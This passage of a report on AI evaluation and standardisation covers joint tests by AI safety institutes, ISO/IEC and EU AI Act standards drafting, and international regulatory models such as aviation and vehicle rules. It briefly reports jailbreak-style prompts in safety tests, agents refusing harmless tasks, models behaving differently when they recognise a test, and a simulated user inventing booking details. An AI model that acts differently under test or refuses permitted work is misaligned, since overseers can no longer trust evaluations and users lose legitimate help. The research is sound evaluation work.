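The institutes have tried common methods in several joint exercises. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in many languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that some of these were probably too easy by then, but the aim was to practise working together. According to TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, the main lesson was that minor differences in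 method can affect the results.

A second exercise examined whether safeguards still work in different languages. It took place in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes put about 700 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by at most 10–15%. The translations probably account for some of this, since a literal translation can produce an unnatural prompt. Most of the results also came from a single run, and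 few people checked the grading in each language.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were harmful, and others were harmless but contained a trap. Depending on the language, one model passed 33–57% of the tasks and the other 14–35%.

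These pass rates illustrate weak construct validity. The exercise was meant to measure safety, but an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. An agent that behaved safely but used the tools badly could therefore get a poor safety score.

The grading was also unreliable. One of the two judge models disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. With errors this large, whether a product passes could depend on which model grades it.

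In another part of the exercise, researchers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested the hacking skills of two models on two sets of security puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the model could process brought almost no benefit. Raising the temperature worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Two models provide limited evidence, but the results suggest that a standard could leave some settings to the tester and should be strict about the questions.

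### The Korea–Singapore test

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether two laboratories get the same answer. The Korean and Singaporean institutes agreed on 12 office tasks, six designed by each, then built their test environments separately. Each institute ran each of three models ten times on every task. In one task, an assistant must arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting mention a possible lawsuit against the other company, which the assistant should disclose only to its own colleagues.

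The institutes shared the judge model and a list of 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They worded the criteria as narrowly as possible, for instance by referring to "API keys" (a type of password for software) instead of "sensitive information". They scored correctness and safety separately, so an agent could not appear safe merely because it never got as far as sending the email. The table gives the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe.

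| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six comparisons, the institutes' scores were within five points of each other, which is encouraging for separately built tests. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 23 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. The model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so almost all of the gap comes from how often it completed the task correctly.

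The ranking also changed. On Korea's tasks, Model B met the largest share of the correctness criteria when Singapore ran them (93.5%), but Model A did when Korea ran them (90.2%). A company that cared mainly about correctness would have chosen a different model depending on which institute's results it used.

Grading probably explains little of this. Human reviewers checked a 10% sample and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The environments differed in several ways, including the software behind the tools, the limits on run length, and the way the agent talked to a simulated user. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept these differences to see whether the same problems would appear under different conditions, but this means nobody can tell which difference affected the scores. A follow-up that changed one component at a time would be more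 useful to a standards committee.

The simulated user, which was another AI model, also introduced errors. In one run, the agent could not confirm a flight booking, and the simulated user supplied a made-up confirmation number, flight times and price. Giving the simulated user more background information reduced such errors. A standard for testing agents would need to specify the simulated user as carefully as the questions.

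The results for Model B also show that a perfect safety score can prove little. Sixty independent runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 5%. Model B's sixty runs were six tasks repeated ten times each, so they establish less than that about other tasks.

### Limits of a careful test

Two laboratories can agree and both be wrong about how a system will perform in use. One cause is contamination, in which a model has trained on the test questions and scores higher than it would on new ones. Keeping the questions secret helps, and in 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results because they came from so few datasets. Secrecy would be more awkward in a binding test,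 because a firm facing a fine would reasonably demand to see the questions it had failed.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. This is a serious problem for ranking models, but less so for setting a minimum standard. A leakage test for kettles is still useful even though nearly every kettle passes it. Similarly, a saturated safety test could still keep bad products off the market, provided that developers have not simply tuned their models to it.

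The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with technical faults but had trouble when a user rephrased a request. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only marginally. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

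There is also a gap between models and systems. The network's guidance covers models, while a law on hiring software applies to the whole system. In February 2026 members agreed that evaluators should test systems, but not on how. In August NIST published a draft on the subject, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. A tailored assessment should fit the hiring software much better than a general benchmark. But if each vendor designs its own, a regulator cannot easily compare their results or hold them to one limit.

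### What the ISO/IEC standards add

The international standards on testing AI mainly provide common definitions and ways of calculating results. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers the performance of classifiers, such as software that sorts applicants into suitable and unsuitable, using measures including precision and recall. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers mathematical methods for checking robustness, for example by proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's output. ISO/IEC 25059 lists qualities that an evaluator might assess, including robustness and how much users can control the system.

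These three standards give laboratories shared definitions of terms such as "recall", but none of them sets a pass mark. NIST is drafting a general framework to fit alongside the unfinished ISO/IEC series on testing AI. That framework would also leave organisations to define their own requirements.

### Is it too early to standardise?

The science is arguably too immature for standards. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". If the Korean and Singaporean institutes had applied a pass mark of 50% to Singapore's tasks, Model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. A standard can also preserve a bad method. If governments had adopted the July 2025 grading scheme, firms might now have to use judges that disagreed with people on a third of tasks in some languages. The Korean and Singaporean institutes did much better a year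 later with narrower criteria, when the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on at least one criterion in about 8% of Singapore's sampled runs.

The usual reply is that standards for how to test can come before standards for what score to reach. NIST's facial recognition tests, for example, have run for years without a pass mark. Some methods seem unlikely to become outdated, such as recording the settings, reporting uncertainty, keeping the final questions separate from those used for tuning, and comparing judge models' judgments with people's. A law could make these methods compulsory now, and a firm that skipped them would be in breach whatever its score. Benchmarks need replacing too often to suit a standard that takes years to revise.

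The reply is convincing for methods but does not yet support pass marks for agents. Laboratories could reduce their disagreements by sharing one copy of the test environment, though any flaw in it would then affect every result. They could also leave a margin, so that only a product well below the pass mark fails. For now the margin might have to be very wide, because two institutes that had planned their test together got results 23 points apart.

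## Drafting a standard and getting agreement on it

Two testing institutes can settle the details of a method between themselves. To turn that method into an international or European standard, they need the agreement of national standards bodies from dozens of countries with different laws and industries. This process is slow and affects how precise the final text is.

### How ISO and IEC agree on a text

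ISO and IEC follow a shared rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. Each country has one vote. Countries that commit to working on a committee's projects are its participating members, and their votes carry the most weight.

| Stage | What happens | What the project needs to continue | Usual ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a new standard | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and four or five that promise to take part | 12 weeks |
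| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | The group's agreement that the draft is ready | None |
| Committee | Participating members comment on the draft | Consensus, or two-thirds of participating members voting if consensus is in doubt | 8–16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
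| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | The same as at enquiry | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | Nothing further | None |

A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Ballots take up 40 to 48 weeks of that, and experts spend much of the rest writing drafts and answering comments. A committee can skip the approval vote if members backed the draft at the enquiry stage and it needs no technical changes.

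The limit on votes against can be stricter than the two-thirds rule. Suppose that 30 participating members vote at enquiry and nobody else does. Twenty votes in favour would meet the two-thirds rule, but the ten against would be a third of the total and exceed the limit, so the draft would fail. Eight opponents are enough to block it if they give technical reasons.

A committee tries to reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any major interest. The easiest way to end such opposition is often to replace a number with "appropriate", or "shall" with "should". This probably helps explain why AI standards contain so few pass marks.

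A committee that wants to publish quickly can issue a technical specification instead of a full standard. This requires only a two-thirds vote of the committee's participating members, without the wider enquiry. ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring the performance of classifiers, is an example.

### The European route

The process for a harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. A working group in JTC 21, the European AI committee, writes the draft. The national standards bodies then hold a public enquiry, usually for 12 weeks, in which they collect comments from anyone interested and vote. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text, which takes about eight more weeks. Larger countries' votes count for more.

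A successful vote has more effect in Europe than at ISO. An ISO member can ignore an ISO standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC must publish every European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

The Vienna Agreement of 1991, between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, between IEC and CENELEC, reduce duplication between international and European standards work. Under each agreement, one side leads the drafting, and the members of both vote on the same text in parallel. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a finished international standard, as they did with ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms.

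This shortcut works only if the international text suits EU law, and the text on quality management did not. The European Commission found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act in how they define risk. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which could include a sales target. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant, that harm counts under the Act even if it costs the software company nothing.

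### Why the AI Act standards are late

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until 13 June 2024, so for the first year the drafters were working from a law that could still change. They had 23 months in all, and less than eleven with the final text. That deadline would have been very ambitious even for an ordinary subject, since the Commission estimates that the average European standard takes six years (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

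In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under their checklist, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, others should be able to reproduce the tests, and requirements should concern the product, not its maker's competence or resources. This last rule makes sense for a product such as a kettle, but it is hard to reconcile with a standard on the maker's quality management, which the AI Act specifically requires.

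CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and in October 2025 their technical boards adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. The boards allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard after a positive enquiry without a formal vote, and gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts already working on them.

By then, only EN 18286 had been cited in the Official Journal. The table shows the latest reported stage of each main standard. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

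| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Public enquiry opened in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft in July 2026 |
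| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft in July 2026 |

EN 18286 took about a year to get from public enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the bias standard would be ready in about October 2027, two months before the rules for hiring software take effect. A company could hardly redesign and retest its software in that time, so it would have to work from the draft and hope that the text did not change much. The bias standard may also take longer than EN 18286, which covers quality management, because the disagreements about bias are harder to settle.

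### Turning rights into technical clauses

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. To turn this into a test, the drafters have to decide which differences between groups count as bias.

Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for a job, and 20 of the older applicants and 40 of the younger ones meet its requirements. Software that selects exactly those 60 for interviews makes no mistakes about who is qualified, but younger applicants are twice as likely to get an interview. To interview both groups at the same rate without changing the total, the employer would have to invite at least ten older applicants who do not meet the requirements and turn away at least ten younger ones who do.

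A standard could define fairness as equal selection rates or as equal treatment of qualified applicants. A laboratory could test either, but neither definition matches the law. Under EU law, an employer may be able to justify a practice that disadvantages an age group if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Job requirements may themselves discriminate, for example by asking for a recent degree without good reason. Courts decide such questions on the facts of each case, so a fixed limit on the gap between groups would pass some unlawful software and fail some lawful software.

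Equality bodies already make these judgments without a standard. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) cites 2025 rulings by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory. Both followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who saw the adverts. The rulings could help drafters choose what to measure, but two decisions about one company's adverts are not enough to set a general limit.

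Harmonised standards have mainly dealt with product safety, and the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that adding fundamental rights "might appear as a new challenge". In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret rights. More lawyers and equality specialists could supply the expertise, but legitimacy is harder to fix because voters cannot remove a standards committee that chooses a bad definition of fairness.

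The drafters could avoid the choice by telling each provider to measure several gaps and record which ones matter for its product and why. That would help an inspector and is probably the easiest text to agree on. But it would let companies pick their own definition of fairness, which worries Napolitano.

### Who writes the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, found that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the membership (Euronews, 2025). Civil society made up 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

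The group sorted members by affiliation but had no official register to check against. According to the Commission, the committee's internal platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert. The result depends heavily on the consultants, without whom companies account for 38% of members. Some consultants presumably work for technology companies and others for public bodies or small firms, but they do not have to name their clients.

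The Commission responded with figures from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. These figures and the campaigners' count could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If all 24 consultants described themselves as independent, 62% of the 143 people the campaigners counted would be classed as non-company. The questionnaire also came later and relied on what people said about themselves.

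Headcounts are a rough guide to influence. Experts write the text, but national bodies vote on it, and a large company can also send staff to the national committees that decide how a country votes. But a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and consumer representatives have experts in every working group.

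These organisations have much less money than the companies taking part. The Commission gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, and this has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. The Commission's evaluation found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part still hold such groups back. A company like Microsoft can pay several people to attend meetings for years, so even having the same number of representatives would not give these groups the same influence.

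The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. The campaigners proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected this because it would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good objection to banning members with conflicts of interest, but a weak one to requiring disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer could declare their employer and still take part.

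The public evidence does not show that companies have weakened the standards. Outsiders could check by comparing successive drafts and finding out who asked for each change, but they cannot see the minutes or most of the drafts. Even the committee's newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), says that projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

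### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit, so on 26 September 2025 she opened an inquiry into the Commission's supervision of them. She began with 13 questions, published in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

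The legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court said that the Commission monitors the drafting of harmonised standards in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The campaigners argued that if the standards are law, the public should also be able to see who writes them and how.

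The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not law. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said that it supervised the work through seven officials registered as observers and through reports that CEN and CENELEC had to submit every six months. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state could formally object.

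CEN and CENELEC emphasised the public enquiry, along with a website and newsletter that they said went beyond their usual practice. Their rules restrict working documents to the participating organisations. A separate code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they share information from a meeting, unless those concerned agree.

In April 2026, Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had ruled on finished standards but left open whether the public could see documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

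In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work meaningfully and was trying to involve civil society more. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Two days later she announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

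The decision mostly favours the Commission, and an ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. But under the Commission's position, the public gets a right to read a harmonised standard only when it takes legal effect, after the committee has made all the important choices. The enquiry lets people comment on one draft without knowing which interests shaped it. Copyright is a reason to withhold drafts, but it hardly applies to a list of the experts' employers. Data protection may apply, though the committee could publish totals by type of employer or ask experts to agree to disclosure when they join.

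### Attempts to go faster

In the United States, NIST has tried to shorten the early stage of drafting. Under its "zero drafts" project, launched in 2025, NIST staff collect suggestions from anyone interested, write a preliminary text and hand it to a standards body, which can change the text and still holds its normal votes. Early topics include testing AI and documenting models and datasets.

Starting from a NIST draft could save a working group months of arguing over a first version, and people can comment on the draft without joining a committee. But whoever writes the first draft usually decides its structure and what it leaves out. If SC 42 often started from NIST's texts, American priorities would have an early advantage, although other countries could vote against the result.

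Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies deliver late or if their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission said that it was not currently planning any but might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

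There are practical reasons for this caution. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, warns that the copyright position is unresolved, which matters if the Commission wants to reuse text from ISO or CEN. It also warns of fragmentation if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before it reforms the wider system. The Commission would also need technical experts, many of whom work for the companies that send people to JTC 21.

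On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed that wider reform, a new regulation to replace the one from 2012. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The main ones are:

- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests;
- clearer rules on when it may use common specifications as a fallback;
- interim documents that firms could use to support conformity before the full standard is ready;
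- a role for other standards organisations when the work is urgent or highly specialised.

The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and provide free access to standards that support EU law. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal includes an expert centre to coordinate strategy.

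Reactions to the proposal have largely followed each organisation's interests. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which expects open-source organisations to benefit, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The small-business association SMEunited objected in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) supported the aims but called for stronger representation of small firms.

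The reform will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards, because the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. The Commission's target of a four-year average is also less impressive given that EN 18286 took about three years and two months from request to adoption, and was still very late by its own deadline. For AI, much of the problem was that the EU set dates for the law before anyone knew how long the standards would take.

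### What speed would cost

Skipping the formal vote saves a few months at most, because the ballot lasts about eight weeks. It also removes the last check on changes made after the enquiry, so a country that supported the draft might have no vote on a clause the working group then rewrote in response to comments. ISO avoids this by skipping the vote only when there are no technical changes. That seems a sensible rule for the AI standards too, although it would slow down the drafts that attract the most criticism.

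Small drafting groups could save much more time, because most of the delay occurred while experts were writing. But small groups make it easier for a few well-resourced participants to control the text. A trade union or consumer group with one AI expert cannot send that person to six drafting groups at once. If CEN and CENELEC use small groups, they have more reason to publish members' affiliations.

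The amount of consensus worth waiting for also depends on the subject. Fast procedures and a large industry presence are relatively safe for a standard on automatic logs, which has to specify which events software records and how long it keeps the records. Engineers from competing companies can probably settle most of this well. Their decisions don't determine anyone's rights, and they can correct mistakes in the next edition.

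Bias is different because an acceptable gap between older and younger applicants is a political and legal judgment. A common specification has an advantage here, which its critics tend to overlook, because the Commission answers to the European Parliament and national governments vote on the text. JTC 21 could write the methods for measuring the gap, and the Commission could set any limit or specify when a provider must justify exceeding it. The limit would still be hard to choose, and industry would lobby the Commission too, but the public would know who chose it and could hold them responsible.

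## Giving a standard legal force across borders

If the European Commission set a limit on bias, the limit would bind firms only when they sell in the EU. A standard binds firms in many countries only if governments agree to follow it or write it into their own laws. Governments have done this for aircraft, ships, banks and cars, and the rules for cars now cover vehicles that AI drives.

### Civil aviation

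The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes technical standards for international flights. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, its Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval.

A state that cannot or will not comply with an ICAO standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, which is called filing a difference. But other states have to recognise its certificates for aircraft and pilots only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A country with poor supervision can therefore lose access to foreign airports.

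In 2015, after ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. That December, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred its airlines from opening American routes. ICAO itself fined nobody. Thailand overhauled its regulator but did not regain the American rating until 2025.

An AI treaty that worked this way would let hesitant governments join and file differences instead of staying out. But if the United States filed a difference on every rule about testing models, the other members would have to choose between accepting untested American models and doing without some of the best ones, a harder choice than most governments faced over Thai airlines.

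### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had trouble keeping its main safety treaty, SOLAS, up to date. Under the 1960 version, an amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that number. Most governments had no objection but never completed the paperwork.

The 1974 version reversed the default for technical amendments. They now take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. A state can still object and avoid being bound.

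Inspectors enforce the rules in port, where they can check the lifeboats and detain a ship that doesn't meet the standard. They treat ships from countries outside the treaty no more favourably, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in such a country.

This procedure would suit AI tests, which need frequent updates. However, it only speeds up amendments to an existing treaty, and there is none on AI testing. Governments would also have to choose the threshold for objections carefully. If they measured objections by share of computing power, as SOLAS does by share of tonnage, the United States could probably block any amendment by itself.

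### Banking

The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, has no power to make law. Its members agree on minimum rules and promise to put them into national law. For example, a bank must have shareholders' capital worth at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs €7 billion to meet both.

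Since 2012, teams from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the Basel text and published a grade. In 2014 they judged the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, which embarrassed the EU but carried no penalty. Members also miss deadlines. They agreed to apply the final part of the post-crisis rules from January 2023, but the EU applied most of it two years late, and American regulators did not propose their version until July 2023.

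Most large banks now follow broadly similar capital rules, even though no treaty requires it. The 2008 crisis showed that bank failures in one country could damage other countries. The Basel Committee's members already supervised banks at home and could restrict their business or take away their licences.

Like the Basel Committee, the network of national AI institutes is informal, and its members could start reviewing one another's testing without a treaty. A critical review might lead a government to give its institute authority over developers, which most institutes still lack.

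### The 1958 vehicle agreement

The UN's 1958 agreement on vehicles lets manufacturers sell in many countries with one approval, which gives them a commercial reason to accept common rules. The agreement has 62 parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan but not the United States, Canada or China, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The revised text, published by the United Nations (2016), works much like SOLAS. After the parties' committee agrees on a regulation, the Secretary-General notifies the parties, who then have six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. The EU casts its member states' votes, so it can block a regulation alone. A country may also decline to apply a particular regulation, or stop applying it after a year's notice.

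Approval then takes place in four steps:

1. A manufacturer submits a type of vehicle to the approval authority of a country that applies the regulation.
2. The authority checks it, often using a designated testing laboratory called a technical service.
3. If the vehicle passes, the authority grants a type approval, and the manufacturer certifies that every vehicle it sells is identical to the approved one.
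4. Other countries that apply the regulation must accept the approval without further testing.

The last step is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results or certificates. As a safeguard, if Japan finds that a car approved in Germany breaks the technical requirements, it tells the German authority and may ban sales until the fault is fixed. Germany must withdraw the approval if the manufacturer has not fixed the fault within three months, or six if no other country objects to an extension.

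The European Commission (2025) notes that the system allowed the EU to repeal more than 50 of its own directives. Its main danger is that a manufacturer can choose where to apply, so one careless authority can let a bad product into dozens of markets.

### Regulation 157 on lane keeping

Regulation 157 comes closest to being a binding international assessment of an AI-driven product. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without continuous input from the driver. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020).

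The original version applied only to passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. With the task this narrow, the drafters could set numerical limits, which appear in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). (UNECE is the UN's regional commission for Europe, which hosts the vehicle forum.)

- At 60 km/h, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At 16.67 metres per second, that is 26.7 metres.
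- Its sensors must detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead.
- It must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 5 km/h.
- It must ask the driver to take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

The regulation also specifies when the car has to avoid a vehicle that cuts in. The tester works out how many seconds remain before a collision if neither vehicle changes speed, starting when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The car must avoid the collision if this time is longer than

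v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds is for the brakes to take effect. If the car is travelling 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) faster than the other vehicle, the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so it does not demand the impossible.

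The technical service runs these tests on a track. It also examines the manufacturer's documents, because track tests cannot cover every situation on a motorway. Where the regulation sets no numerical limit, the car must manage risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". In December 2021 Germany's motor transport authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under the regulation.

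In 2022, the UN forum adopted an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2022) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

Traffic law remains national, so approval of a car does not determine what its driver may do. The car must also handle road rules that differ between countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) reports that in July 2026 carmakers and parts suppliers proposed that an authority consult the other countries concerned at least 30 days before granting an approval. A UN working party has since backed an amended version. Countries evidently want some say before they accept another authority's judgment, even for lane keeping.

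### The wider regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum voted for rules on fully self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, so they have until late January 2027 to object. They probably won't block it, because those that took part in the June vote supported it unanimously.

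The UN forum adopted matching rules under a separate 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. That agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. A party that votes for a regulation is expected to start its own adoption process but can decide against adopting it, according to the American road safety agency, NHTSA (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The American law firm Sidley Austin expected that the United States "almost certainly will not" write the text into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). China told the forum that it was basing a national regulation on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

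The new rules contain far fewer numbers than Regulation 157. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads. After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety problems, and the vehicles must record safety-related data.

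The draft requires that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in it. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group acknowledged in March 2026 that the rules relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This approach is understandable, since nobody can list every situation a driverless car will meet in a city. But two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case, and the 1958 agreement would require other authorities to accept the more lenient one's approval.

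Experts are already working on the gaps. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises papers from October in which Britain identified requirements that had no matching assessment, and Japan raised concerns about vehicles in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find out why the vehicle crashed. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system, partly to avoid product-specific AI test procedures and new approvals whenever a model changes. This would suit manufacturers but also move the vehicle rules closer to the process standards that already dominate AI.

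### World trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) can give a voluntary international standard some legal force. Article 2.4 requires governments to use a relevant international standard as a basis for their technical regulations if one exists or is nearly complete, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as protecting health. A regulation that follows the standard for such an objective is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

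In the best-known case, Peru complained to the WTO in 2001 about an EU regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a Pacific species. The international food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, also allowed other species if the label made the difference clear, for example with "Pacific sardines".

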